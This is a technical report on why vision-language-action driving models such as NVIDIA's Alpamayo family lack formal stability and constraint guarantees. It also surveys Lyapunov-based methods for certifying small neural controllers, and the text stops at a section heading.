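# Stability and constraint guarantees for vision-language-action driving models: why they are missing and what verification would require

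## How vision-language-action models drive, and what a guarantee would state

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images, text and measurements of a vehicle's own state, and outputs driving actions. The design comes from robotics, where it controls arms and grippers, and researchers have adapted it to cars in the last few years. It is appealing because a network trained on web-scale images and text has general knowledge that lets it connect a siren with yielding, or snow with poor grip, without a programmer writing those rules.

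A VLA driving model comes with no proof of how the car will behave. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* that "pure end-to-end nets lack formal guarantees". In *VLM-CASE*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed driving systems built on language models, including VLA models, and found none with a safety guarantee in its structure. What would someone have to model, assume and prove before claiming that a car driven by a VLA model is stable and stays within its limits? How much of that can existing methods already supply?

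### The network and its outputs

*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of these models as $a_t = H(F(x \mid \theta))$. The input $x$ is everything the network receives at time $t$. It typically includes six to eight camera images, sometimes laser-scanner points, an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection", and the speed, acceleration and steering angle of the ego vehicle (the car the system is driving). The backbone $F$ is a vision-language model with trained parameters $\theta$. It encodes the images as vectors and combines them with the text into one internal representation. The action head $H$ converts that representation into an action $a_t$. Some heads are the language model's ordinary text output. Others are small networks that compute numbers directly, scorers that pick one path from a set of candidates,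 or diffusion models that start from random noise and refine it into a path.

The form of the action a model outputs matters for proving guarantees, because it determines how much conventional software sits between the network and the wheels.

*EMMA* (2024), a model trained on Waymo's driving data, reads and writes motion data as text. One of its published prompts places the car at coordinate 0.0, 0.0, lists its recent positions, speeds and accelerations as decimals (the car is accelerating from 0.94 to 3.98 metres per second), and asks for its trajectory, or planned motion, over the next five seconds. The model writes the trajectory as decimals too. *MindVLA-U1* (2026) argues that text output is too imprecise for physical control because language models describe rough positions well but exact coordinates badly.

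A more common output is a list of waypoints, which are positions the car should reach at set times. In *CLEAR* (2026), a VLA model produces the waypoints, and a second network, trained with reinforcement learning, adjusts their sideways positions at fixed distances ahead and sets a final speed. A separate controller then converts the adjusted waypoints and speed into vehicle commands.

*OpenEMMA* (2024) has its model output two lists instead, one of speeds and one of curvatures (how tightly the car turns). Multiplying speed by curvature gives the rate at which the heading changes, and adding up headings and speeds over time gives the path. This always produces a connected curve, but the tyres may not have enough grip to follow it. For example, the format allows a speed of 20 metres per second with the curvature of a 10-metre-radius bend, which would require a sideways acceleration of about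 four times gravity.

Finally, a model can output steering, throttle and brake values directly, as DriveGPT4 does alongside a written explanation. Clipping each value in software guarantees that every command stays within the hardware's range, but it doesn't determine where the car goes.

All of these can come from a single end-to-end model. The alternative, which Hu and colleagues call a dual system, pairs a slow language model with a fast planner. In DriveVLM, for example, the language model analyses the scene and a conventional planning pipeline works out the motion. The main reason for the split is computing time. Jiang and colleagues describe running a vision network plus a language model 30 times a second on automotive hardware as a serious obstacle. In Yang and colleagues' system, the language model runs once every 2 seconds and a conventional controller runs 20 times a second, so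 the car carries out about forty commands on one reading of the scene. The language model only labels the road surface, the weather, the time of day and the lighting, and those labels set limits for the controller.

### One cycle, from camera frame to wheels

An ego vehicle is keeping its lane in slow traffic at 4 metres per second when the car ahead begins to slow down. The VLA model takes a frame from the cameras, the current speed and the route instruction, and returns a trajectory as a series of waypoints. A tracking controller, which is conventional software, then turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

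*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) spells out one such controller. It belongs to Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 routes in the driving simulator CARLA, and runs with identical settings for every planner under test. From waypoints $p_1, \dots, p_N$ it computes a desired speed

$$v_{\text{des}} = \frac{10}{N-1}\sum_i \lVert p_{i+1}-p_i\rVert,$$

which is the average spacing of the points times ten, as befits points a tenth of a second apart. For steering it aims at a waypoint about 4 metres ahead. Both steering and throttle follow a PID rule, a weighted sum of the current error, the error accumulated over recent steps (40 of them here) and the error's rate of change. The brake comes on when the desired speed is under 0.4 metres per second, or when the car is going more than 10% faster than desired.

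If the model responds to the slowing car with waypoints 0.35 metres apart, the desired speed is 3.5, the ratio is 1.14, and the car brakes. With waypoints 0.37 metres apart, the ratio is 1.08 and the brake stays off, although the plan called for a lower speed. The averaging also gives two paths of equal length and duration the same desired speed, even if one is steady and the other runs fast and then stops hard. Frequent replanning may well hide most of these effects in ordinary driving, but a proof about the planned path does not by itself establish how the car will move.

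Then the car moves, the cameras deliver a new frame, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action changes the next input. Training is usually open-loop, meaning that the model's outputs don't affect its next input. According to *Beyond Planning* (2026), developers supervise end-to-end driving networks at the level of the plan. The paper proposes putting a mathematical model of the vehicle inside the training process, so that the training error reflects the resulting motion. *Hydra-NeXt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that planners trained open-loop react poorly to other road users and risk producing paths that a car cannot physically follow. *LMDrive* (2024) adds that developers who skip closed-loop tests give too little attention to accumulating errors. A slightly wrong steering angle makes the next image slightly less like the training data, which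 makes the next output a little worse, and so on.

### Stability

Stability means that small deviations from the intended motion, such as these errors, stay small and die out instead of building up. For example, let $e$ be the ego vehicle's sideways distance from the centre of its lane, and suppose, as a simplification, that the controller halves this distance at each step. An offset of 1 metre becomes 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. Formally, the intended motion is asymptotically stable if, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is a margin $\delta$ such that a car starting within $\delta$ of that motion always stays within $\varepsilon$ of it, and the deviation tends to zero.

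Checking this start by start would take for ever. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way round that in 1892. Look for a function $V$ of the deviation that is zero on the intended motion, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step:

$$V(0)=0, \qquad V(e)>0 \ \text{ and } \ V(e_{\text{next}})<V(e) \ \text{ for } e\neq 0.$$

$V$ behaves like the energy of a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl. If a suitable continuous function of this kind exists, the deviation must shrink to zero, and proving this requires no simulation. For the halving controller, $V(e)=e^2$ works because each step cuts it to a quarter of its previous value. A real car has a heading, a speed and a rate of turn as well as an offset, so $V$ must depend on all four, and it is hard to find a function that decreases for every combination. Often $V$ decreases only in some region around the intended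 motion. The proof then covers the starting states where $V$ is below a threshold, chosen so that all of these states lie inside that region.

Delay can make an otherwise stable controller unstable. Suppose the car starts 1 metre left of centre, and the same controller subtracts half of the offset from three steps ago instead of half of the current one. The car crosses the centre, swings out to 1.25 metres on the right, then to 1.5 metres on the left, and the swings keep growing. A stability proof therefore has to account for a large network's computing time, and a Lyapunov function for the delayed loop has to depend on the last few offsets as well as the present one.

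### Constraints and the safe set

Stability alone doesn't make a car safe, because a car can stably follow a path that leads into the vehicle ahead. A car can also weave within its lane indefinitely without hitting anything, even though it isn't stable. The other property worth proving is constraint satisfaction, which means that the car never leaves a defined set of permitted states or actions. In the running example, the permitted states are those with the wheels between the lane markings and a positive gap to the car in front.

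Being in a permitted state now is not enough, though. Suppose the car ahead has stopped and the ego vehicle is 10 metres behind it, doing 20 metres per second. The gap is positive, so the state is permitted. But braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 25 metres, and if there is no room to swerve, a crash is already certain. The safe set leaves such states out. It contains only the states from which the car can remain within its constraints from now on. In symbols, if $s$ is the state, $u$ a command and $f(s,u)$ the state that follows, then for every $s$ in the safe set $S$ there is at least one available command $u$ with $f(s,u)$ also in $S$. A controller that starts in $S$ and always picks such a command never leaves it, by simple induction. (A safety filter, which alters a proposed command as little as it can, is one way to force that choice.)

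The safe set depends on physical quantities, such as tyre grip, for which the car may not have accurate values. Yang and colleagues note that snow cuts the available grip by half or more compared with dry asphalt. Halving the grip doubles the braking distance from 25 metres to 50. Steering uses some of the same grip as braking, so the car needs even more distance to stop in a bend.

Conventional planners include these requirements explicitly. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) gives the standard formulation, in which the planner minimises a cost over the next $N$ steps, subject to $s_{i+1}=f(s_i,u_i)$, upper and lower limits on states and commands, and the requirement that every $s_i$ lie in collision-free space. This is not a full guarantee, because it covers only $N$ steps and does not show that a solution will exist at the next cycle. But the planner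 enforces the limits as hard constraints on every output. The expression $H(F(x \mid \theta))$ does not include a vehicle model, limits or collision-free space.

Developers can try to teach a model the limits during training. Most VLA driving models begin by imitating recorded expert drives, and some are then trained with reinforcement learning that penalizes unsafe actions. *VLSA* (2025), which deals with robots rather than cars, points out that this makes safety a soft objective. Penalties are useful because they make violations rarer, but they do not rule them out.

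### What a guarantee consists of

A guarantee is a statement proved for every situation that its listed assumptions allow. For the car in its lane it would need four things:

- A model of the system: equations for how the ego vehicle's position, heading and speed respond to commands, and for how the car ahead may move.
- A specification, for example that the gap never falls below 2 metres and the offset never exceeds half a metre.
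- Assumptions. The road offers at least a stated grip, the car ahead brakes no harder than 8 metres per second squared, the measured gap is wrong by half a metre at most, and commands take effect within a tenth of a second.
- A proof that every motion the model and the assumptions allow meets the specification.

A benchmark score is a different kind of claim from a guarantee. If a model completed all 220 Bench2Drive routes without a failure, and those routes were a random sample of driving, the result would show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1.4% per route. A rate of 1.4% would be far too high for a real car, and even that bound doesn't hold for driving in general, because the routes are a fixed list covering 44 types of scenario in a simulator.

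A proof, however, guarantees nothing once its assumptions fail, for example when the car ahead brakes harder than assumed. A test exercises the whole system, including bugs that the equations leave out, so proof isn't simply better than testing. The system of Yang and colleagues shows how much a guarantee can depend on an assumption. It completed all its simulated trials, and its controller stays within limits derived from a formal safety model. Those limits depend on the language model's label for the road surface. If the model labels a snowy road "dry", the calculation is valid for a dry road but not for the one the car is on.

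For a VLA model the first item on the list is already a problem. Write $c$ for the process that turns a traffic situation into camera images, and $T$ for the tracking controller. Leaving the text and speed inputs aside, one cycle of the closed loop is

$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\; T(H(F(c(s_t) \mid \theta)))\big).$$

Engineers have usable equations for $f$, at least for the ego vehicle, and $T$ can be as short as the controller above. $F$ and $H$ are very large, but they are fixed functions that anyone with the parameters can evaluate. Nobody has an equation for $c$ that gives the image for every street, sun angle and dirty lens. The lack of one partly explains a pattern that *Commit2Drive* (2026) describes in current research, where developers use data, losses and rewards to encourage consistency between a driving model's language and its actions, while guaranteed constraints come mainly from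 rule-based software outside the VLA planner.

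## NVIDIA's Alpamayo models: what the design limits and what it leaves unproved

Alpamayo is a family of VLA driving models from the chip company NVIDIA. It is a good test case because NVIDIA has published the weights, the code for running the models and a long technical paper, so anyone can look up where the design sets a limit. The paper, *Alpamayo-R1* (Cao, Che and colleagues, 2025), describes the model released as Alpamayo 1. Alpamayo 1.5, with about 10 billion parameters, came out in March 2026. Alpamayo 2 Super followed in August, with 34 billion parameters and a need for about 70 gigabytes of GPU memory. NVIDIA offers it as a teacher for smaller models that fit in a car. Alpamayo 2 Edge, released in October 2026, has a 2-billion-parameter backbone and runs on NVIDIA's in-car computer.

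The models share most of their design. A vision-language backbone reads the camera images, the car's recent motion and any text, and writes a short explanation of what the car should do. A second network, the action expert, then produces the motion. In versions 1 and 1.5, it outputs a series of accelerations and curvatures, which a few lines of arithmetic turn into waypoints.

### Images in, reasoning out

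Most of the experiments by Cao and colleagues use two forward cameras, a 120-degree wide-angle and a 30-degree telephoto. The model card for version 1.5, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), lists four frames from each of four cameras, covering 0.4 seconds, plus 16 past positions of the car. Version 2 Super accepts input from up to seven cameras.

The input format fixes how many pixels enter the network, but not what they show. Version 1.5 shrinks each image to 320 by 576 pixels. At that size, a pedestrian half a metre wide and 50 metres away is two or three pixels wide in a 120-degree camera and about eleven in the telephoto. The backbone then compresses the image further. In the first model, an image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 vectors. Cao and colleagues also tried an encoder that uses 8 vectors per image, and the average error of the planned path fell slightly. That result is useful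 for reducing computing time, but an average over many drives can't show whether the compressed image still represents the distant pedestrian.

NVIDIA calls the written explanation a Chain of Causation. To create training examples, human annotators watch the two seconds before a driver reacts, pick out what mattered, such as a stopped car or a red light, and choose the driver's decision from a fixed list of seven options for speed and eight for steering. A large AI model labels most of the data in a similar way. The first dataset had 700,000 video segments. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) reports roughly 3.7 million explanations and 115,000 hours of video for that version.

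The fixed list limits the labels, but the model writes ordinary text and can produce a sentence that matches no entry. The entries also don't specify numerical values. "Lead obstacle following", for example, means keeping a safe time gap to the vehicle ahead, but the definition doesn't give the gap in seconds. The text can also be wrong. In one published example, a model trained only by imitation approached construction barriers but described a straightforward drive behind a red car. After further training, its text mentioned the barriers and a move to the right.

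### From random noise to a path

The action expert generates a path by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion method behind many image generators. A path consists of 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one pair per tenth of a second, so it is a list of 128 numbers. During training, the software takes a recorded list $a$, draws a list of random numbers $\epsilon$, and mixes the two:

$$a_t = t\,a + (1-t)\,\epsilon.$$

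The network receives the mixture and the scene, and learns to output $a-\epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the recorded motion. When driving, it starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps, each adding a tenth of the predicted direction. If the network always pointed at one recorded motion, the ten steps would end exactly on it. But several motions usually fit a scene, and the starting noise helps determine which one comes out. With a parked van ahead, one noise sample may lead to passing it on the left and another to stopping behind it.

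During training the backbone also learns to write the same 128 numbers as tokens, the units of text that a language model outputs. For this, the software divides the range of each number into equal bins and gives each bin a token. *MindVLA-U1* objects that such tokens impose a "precision floor" below what physical control needs. The effect is easy to estimate. Suppose 256 bins cover accelerations from −10 to 10 metres per second squared. Each bin is then 0.078 wide, and rounding can be off by 0.039. If the error always points the same way, it shifts the final position by

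$$\tfrac12 \times 0.039 \times 6.4^2 \approx 0.8 \text{ metres}$$

after 6.4 seconds. Curvature errors matter more at speed, because the sideways shift grows with the square of the distance travelled. (Frequent replanning removes much of this in practice.)

*MindVLA-U1* describes Alpamayo-R1 as recovering its path from these tokens, but Cao and colleagues write in their training section that the model doesn't use them when driving. The action expert works from the images, the motion history and the reasoning. Compared with a version that output its path as six learned tokens, flow matching raised the share of paths with comfortable acceleration from 44% to 97% and roughly doubled the distance driven between at-fault incidents in simulation. Rounding is one of the easier errors to handle in a proof because the width of the bin determines its worst case, but nobody has a comparable figure for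 how far the network's chosen motion can be from a safe one.

### What the motion model rules out

The arithmetic that produces the waypoints is a unicycle model, which treats the car as a single wheel that rolls in the direction it points. With position $x, y$, heading $\theta$, speed $v$, acceleration $a$ and curvature $\kappa$, one step of a tenth of a second is

$$v' = v + 0.1\,a, \qquad \theta' = \theta + 0.1\,\kappa v + 0.005\,\kappa a,$$
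$$x' = x + 0.05\,(v\cos\theta + v'\cos\theta'), \qquad y' = y + 0.05\,(v\sin\theta + v'\sin\theta').$$

A car travelling at 4 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared slows to 3.8 metres per second and moves 0.39 metres in one step.

This gives a small but real guarantee that the path has no gaps or sideways jumps, whatever 128 finite numbers the network produces. Cao and colleagues call such paths kinematically feasible, meaning that their geometry is possible. A car may still be unable to drive them, because the equations don't model the tyres or the steering motor. As with OpenEMMA's speeds and curvatures, a path can require more grip than the road provides. The curvature can also go from 0 to 0.1 per metre between two neighbouring points. In a car whose axles are 2.8 metres apart, the front wheels would have to turn by almost 16 degrees in a tenth of a second, far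 faster than ordinary steering allows. The 3% of paths outside the comfort range in the comparison above came from a model that used these equations.

The unicycle model's equations also don't represent other cars, road edges or traffic lights. Suppose the car ahead has stopped 3 metres away. Braking from 4 metres per second at 2 metres per second squared takes 4 metres, so the model returns a smooth, connected path that ends a metre inside the stopped car.

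A later component could correct this. NVIDIA's published simulator settings for Alpamayo 2 Super include a trajectory optimiser, but it is off by default.

### What training adds

NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 in three stages. In the first, the backbone learned to predict the recorded motions as tokens and the action expert learned flow matching. In the second, the model imitated the Chain of Causation explanations and the accompanying motions. Neither stage has a collision term in its loss, so training does not favor a path that misses a parked car over one that clips it when both are equally close to the recorded path.

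Collisions enter in the third stage, which uses reinforcement learning. For each scene the model generates a group of outputs, and the training software scores them. One score, from 0 to 5, comes from another AI model that grades the explanation. A second is 1 if the explanation matches the path and 0 if it doesn't. The third concerns the path itself:

$$r_{\text{traj}} = \lambda_{\text{L2}}\lVert x_{\text{pred}}-x_{\text{expert}}\rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{coll}}\,\mathbb{I}[\text{collision}] + \lambda_{\text{jerk}}\,J.$$

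Here $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the path hits something and 0 otherwise, and $J$ measures abruptness. The weights $\lambda$ must be negative for the terms to act as penalties. There is no separate term for leaving the road or running a red light. The model learns about those only from the human drivers it imitates and from the explanations.

The algorithm then favours outputs that score above their group's average. It compares them using $A_i = r_i - \bar r$, where $r_i$ is the score of output $i$ and $\bar r$ is the group's average. If every path in the group hits something, the collision penalty lowers $r_i$ and $\bar r$ by the same amount and cancels out, so it has no effect in scenes where the model fails every time. A further term penalises the model for moving far from its imitation-trained version, which keeps the training steady but also keeps the model's behaviour close to what it learned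 by imitation.

The rewards do help. Cao and colleagues measured the effect of each on a model with half a billion parameters, using recorded scenes and the most likely of six outputs:

| Training | Average path error | Explanation grade (0–5) | Explanation matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With explanation reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
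| With consistency reward as well | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With safety reward as well | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The second row gives a reason not to treat the explanations as evidence of safety. Rewarding good explanations improved them, but the paths agreed with them less often than before. The safety reward cut close encounters by about two fifths, but they still occurred in 3.7% of scenes, as one would expect when a reward penalizes them without enforcing a limit.

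All of this still happens on recordings, where the model's output never changes the next image. In 2026 NVIDIA added AlpaGym, which trains a model while it drives in simulation. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* explains that driving in a closed loop exposes compounding errors that fixed datasets miss. For Alpamayo 2 Edge, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that this training improved closed-loop driving by 48.9% over the best version without it. The size of the gain suggests that training on recordings had missed a lot.

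### The closed-loop tests

NVIDIA tests the models in AlpaSim, a simulator built from recordings of real drives. Software reconstructs each scene in 3D so it can render what the cameras would see if the car left the recorded route. The model plans a path from the rendered images, a tracking controller follows it, and the simulator moves the car and renders the next images. The simulated car follows a bicycle model, which has separate front and rear wheels and is more detailed than the unicycle model used to generate the path. The car's motion can therefore differ slightly from the plan even in simulation.

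Cao and colleagues tested the models in 75 difficult scenarios of 20 seconds each, about 25 minutes of driving. A run ended when the car left the road or came too close to another road user. The version without reasoning left the road in 17% of scenarios (plus or minus 3) and Alpamayo-R1 in 11% (plus or minus 2). Close encounters fell from 4% (plus or minus 3) to 3% (plus or minus 2), so the paper's "25% reduction" could easily be chance. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres. When only at-fault close encounters were counted, it rose only from 0.86 to 0.87.

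NVIDIA chose these scenarios because they are hard, so little can be inferred about ordinary driving from the half-kilometre figure. Two features of the set-up matter more here. The other vehicles and pedestrians replayed their recorded movements, so none of them reacted to the ego vehicle. The evaluation also excluded incidents in which the car was more than 4 metres from its recorded route, to limit the effect of rendering errors. This is a sensible precaution against false alarms, but it removes the largest deviations, which a stability test most needs to include.

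In a later, larger test on 913 reconstructed scenes, NVIDIA reports a score of 1.50 (plus or minus 0.13) for Alpamayo 2 Super, compared with 1.37 (plus or minus 0.10) for version 1.5. Cao and colleagues also had their model drive a test car through city traffic without human intervention, but they don't report how far it drove.

### Why no guarantee follows

Better scores would not turn these results into a guarantee, for several separate reasons.

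Training reduces losses that are averaged over recorded scenes, so a model can have a low average loss and still do terribly in a few of them. On one test set, adding reasoning reduced the average path error by 4 centimetres, from 0.834 to 0.794 metres. A 40-metre error in one scene out of a thousand would raise the average by about the same amount. The metric can also understate the error of the path the car drives, because it counts only the best of six sampled paths.

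The model draws its outputs at random. A car that replans ten times a second makes 36,000 draws an hour. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, there would be a 3.5% chance of at least one dangerous path per hour. This is not an accident rate, because draws from neighbouring frames aren't independent and a bad path may last only a tenth of a second. Using the same starting noise every time would make the model give the same output for the same input, which makes testing easier, and NVIDIA's example code fixes the random seed. But someone would still have to prove that the output is safe for every input.

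There is also no equation for how a traffic situation turns into camera images. AlpaSim computes images from the car's position, but only for a limited set of scenes, near the routes of the original drives, and with rendering errors. A proof would have to cover every scene that its assumptions allow, including streets that nobody has recorded.

Errors also take the car into situations that the training data barely covers. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which accompanies a small open driving model, describes a well-known case, the copycat problem. In most recordings the car's speed hardly changes, so a network can do well in training by keeping the current speed. When the car ahead slows down, such a network brakes too late. The gap is then smaller than in most recordings of human drivers, and the network has to plan from an unfamiliar view. Closed-loop training helps by adding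 some of these states to the training data, but it cannot add all of them.

Finally, Alpamayo's training produces a set of parameters but no certificate of stability or constraint satisfaction that someone else could check. A stability certificate would be a Lyapunov function $V$ with a proof that it decreases at every step. A constraint certificate would be a safe set $S$ with a proof that the model's commands keep the car inside it. One could in principle look for a certificate after training, but checking it would require bounding the output of a network with billions of parameters over every image the car might record in a region of states.

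### A stable tracking controller is not enough

One could object that the network only generates the path, while a tracking controller that engineers can analyse does the steering. If the controller provably brings the car back to its path, why isn't that enough?

Alpamayo's waypoints are positions relative to the car at the moment of planning, so every new path starts at the car. Suppose the car has drifted half a metre to the left of its lane centre. The next path starts half a metre to the left too, and the tracking controller, which compares the car's position with the path, has no error to correct. Only the model can undo the drift, by drawing a path that leads back. A proof about the inner loop, where the controller keeps the car on the current path, therefore doesn't cover the outer loop, where the model redraws the path from each new view.

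The outer loop has a delay, because the car acts on images that are already old. Let $y$ be the sideways offset from the lane centre, and suppose that each new path moves the car back at a speed proportional to the offset, with strength $k$. If the total delay is $\tau$ seconds, then

$$y'(t) = -k\,y(t-\tau), \qquad k,\tau>0.$$

To find out when the offset dies out, try a solution of the form $y=e^{\lambda t}$. It works if $\lambda = -k e^{-\lambda\tau}$. The borderline case is a swing that neither grows nor shrinks, where $\lambda = i\omega$ for some frequency $\omega > 0$. Separating the real and imaginary parts gives $\cos\omega\tau = 0$ and $\omega = k\sin\omega\tau$. As the delay grows from zero, this first happens at $\omega\tau=\pi/2$ with $\omega = k$. The loop is therefore stable exactly when

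$$k\tau < \frac{\pi}{2}.$$

With a delay of half a second, $k$ must stay below about 3.1 per second. At that limit, the car weaves with a period of $4\tau$, or two seconds, because each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late.

Cao and colleagues measured 99 milliseconds from images to path on a workstation graphics card. For Alpamayo 2 Edge on the in-car computer, an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page gives 160 to 190 milliseconds. At 190 milliseconds the limit on $k$ would be about 8, but the camera, the wait for the next plan and the steering all add delay, so half a second is a cautious but plausible total. Even then, reaching the limit of 3.1 would mean responding to a 1-metre offset by moving sideways at 3.1 metres per second, which is violent. Gentle lane keeping takes a few seconds to correct an offset, so $k$ is below 1. The loop is therefore probably well within the stable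 range on an ordinary road, although a real car has less margin than this equation implies because steering changes the heading before it changes the offset.

A VLA model has no stated $k$. One could estimate it by shifting the car sideways in simulation and measuring how the planned path changes, but the result would hold only for that scene. Where lane markings are faint, the model might hardly respond to the offset, so $k$ would be close to zero and the car could drift. Near an obstacle, it might respond very sharply. If the car is heading straight for a traffic island that it could pass on either side, a shift of a few centimetres, or just a different noise sample, may switch the path from one side to the other, which in effect makes $k$ enormous. KE:SAI points out that a network trained to output a single average path steers between the branches of a fork, whereas a diffusion planner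 can choose one. This is a clear improvement within one plan, but nothing in the sampling forces the next plan to take the same branch. The motion history that Alpamayo receives should make such switches rarer, and *MindVLA-U1* carries a memory from frame to frame, partly because separately planned stretches of motion don't join up smoothly, but neither measure comes with a bound.

The delay also varies. In the timings for Alpamayo-R1, 40 tokens of reasoning take 70 of the 99 milliseconds, and a version without reasoning needs only 29. At that rate, an explanation twice as long would bring the total to about 170 milliseconds. Alpamayo 2 Edge writes an explanation only when the scene requires one, which saves computing time on easy roads but can make the response slower in complicated scenes. For a delay that can change at any moment, a classical theorem replaces $\pi/2$ with the slightly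 stricter limit of $3/2$, where $\tau$ is the longest possible delay. Using this limit requires setting a maximum length for the explanation and verifying that the hardware always meets the deadline, which are both ordinary engineering tasks.

Models that output driving commands directly, such as DriveGPT4, have no inner loop to analyse because the network is the whole controller. This makes the system simpler to describe, but nothing corrects the car between two outputs, whereas a tracking controller can run many times per plan and respond to a gust of wind or a bump. A steering angle is also harder to check than a path. A path gives the car's planned position in three seconds' time, which software can compare with the positions of other cars. To check a steering angle, the software first has to predict where it leads, which depends on commands the model hasn't produced yet. LMDrive falls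 between the two designs because it outputs steering, throttle and brake values but computes them from predicted waypoints.

### Does understanding the scene matter more than a proof?

NVIDIA (2026) argues for models like Alpamayo on the grounds that rare, complex situations, the "long tail", are among the toughest problems in automated driving, and that handling them takes models that can reason about cause and effect. Cao and colleagues add that driving networks trained by imitation remain brittle in these situations. NVIDIA doesn't compare this approach with formal proof, but its reasoning supports an argument against narrow proofs. A proof that the car keeps its distance on a dry motorway holds only under its assumptions, and serious accidents may well happen mostly where such assumptions fail. If so, a model that can interpret a police officer's hand signal could prevent more accidents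 than one proven only to keep a safe following distance.

The argument is serious, but the published evidence for it is limited. As NVIDIA would expect, reasoning helps most on difficult scenes, where it reduced the average path error by about 12% compared with a version that only outputs paths. On more ordinary scenes the reduction was less than 5%. The drop in road departures in AlpaSim also supports the argument.

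KE:SAI's small model scores higher in AlpaSim than both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, although it uses only the front camera and writes no explanations. It has 68 million parameters, and KE:SAI trained it in under a day on about 1,800 hours of public driving data. Alpamayo 1.5 has about 150 times as many parameters and was trained on 80,000 hours of driving. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because KE:SAI's training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes, which may have made the rendered images more familiar. AlpaSim may also contain few situations where reading a hand signal matters. The result doesn't show that reasoning is useless, but it does mean a good AlpaSim score is weak evidence that reasoning helps.

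NVIDIA's own figures also show the models getting better at answering questions about traffic without clearly getting better at driving. Between version 1.5 and version 2 Super, the backbone grew from 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the score on LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes, rose from 74.2 to 79.2. The average path error on difficult scenes fell only from 0.916 to 0.911 metres, and the gain in AlpaSim was about as large as its margin of error. Determining whether the reasoning makes driving safer would require counting accidents in rare situations on real roads, with and without the reasoning, and nobody has published such a count for Alpamayo.

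A driving system can also combine understanding with proof, although the argument is framed as a choice between them. A proved limit on following distance can stay in force while a model interprets the officer's signal. NVIDIA doesn't present the model as sufficient on its own. In the model cards, it calls for further testing of the complete system before deployment, and it feeds the model's explanations into Halos, its separate safety system.

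## Neural controllers with a proof of stability

Some neural networks have a proof of stability, but they are tiny compared with Alpamayo and control simulated pendulums, drones and simple vehicles with known equations of motion. Yang, Dai and colleagues give the clearest example in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024). They train a controller and a Lyapunov function together, then use a verification program to prove that the function decreases throughout a region of states.

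The approach goes back to Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*. Instead of looking for a Lyapunov function $V$ by hand, they let a neural network learn it. Their software samples states $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and computes a penalty, the Lyapunov risk:

$$L = \frac1N\sum_i \big[\max(0,-V(x_i)) + \max(0,\dot V(x_i))\big] + V(0)^2.$$

Here $\dot V$ is the rate at which $V$ changes as the system moves, and 0 is the target state. The penalty is zero if $V$ is zero at the target and is neither negative nor rising at any sampled state. A solver called dReal then searches the whole region, apart from a tiny ball around the target, for states that break these conditions. Any it finds go into the training data. If dReal proves that there are none, the conditions hold everywhere it searched.

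Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, point out that the first version's controllers did not hold the system still at the target, which makes the convergence guarantee unsound. Yang and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the network's output at the target, so that the controller always gives the right command there. They also construct $V$ to be zero at the target and positive everywhere else, so they only have to prove that it decreases.

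### Training until the counterexamples run out

The aim is a large region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system is certain to settle at its target. Yang and colleagues choose a box $B$ of states around the target and a threshold $\rho$. With $x'$ as the state one step after $x$, they require that for every $x$ in $B$

$$V(x)\ge\rho \quad\text{or}\quad \big(V(x')\le(1-\kappa)V(x)\ \text{ and }\ x'\in B\big),$$

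where $\kappa$ is a small positive number. The states in $B$ with $V$ below $\rho$ form the certified region. A system that starts there can never leave, because $V$ keeps falling and the next state is always in the box. A stability proof of this kind therefore also proves constraint satisfaction, provided that the certified region lies within the constraints.

Earlier methods required $V$ to decrease everywhere in the box, but certified only the largest region inside it with a constant value of $V$ along its boundary. In one example in the paper, these methods certify a circle of area 3.14, while the new condition certifies the whole surrounding square, of area 4.

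A small invented controller shows how the training works. Suppose a car is $e$ metres left of its lane centre, with $e$ between 0.5 and 2.5, and a network chooses a correction $c(e)$, so that the next offset is $e-c(e)$. Take $V=e^2$. The network consists of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Its first version is

$$c(e) = 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(e) - \mathrm{ReLU}(e-1).$$

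At 1 metre the correction is 0.5, which moves the car back towards the centre. The software then searches for violations by starting from random offsets and moving each one in the direction that makes the violation worse. One search starts at 2.2 metres, where the correction is −0.1, and reaches 2.5 metres, where the correction is −0.25 and the car moves away from the centre. The software adds that offset to the training examples. Suppose retraining switches on a third neuron, which adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(e-1.5)$ to the correction. The correction at 2.5 metres is now 0.75, and further searches find no violations.

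Yang and colleagues use this loop to train the controller and $V$ together, and add penalties that enlarge the region and keep the weights small. The search takes little compute because it needs only gradients, so they can leave the compute-intensive verification until training ends.

However, failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. Li and colleagues trained a controller for a drone whose state has twelve numbers. More than a million simulated flights all reached the target, but longer searches often still found states where $V$ didn't decrease. Because of those states, this $V$ can't prove that the drone won't crash, although they don't show that it would.

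### Proving a bound for every state at once

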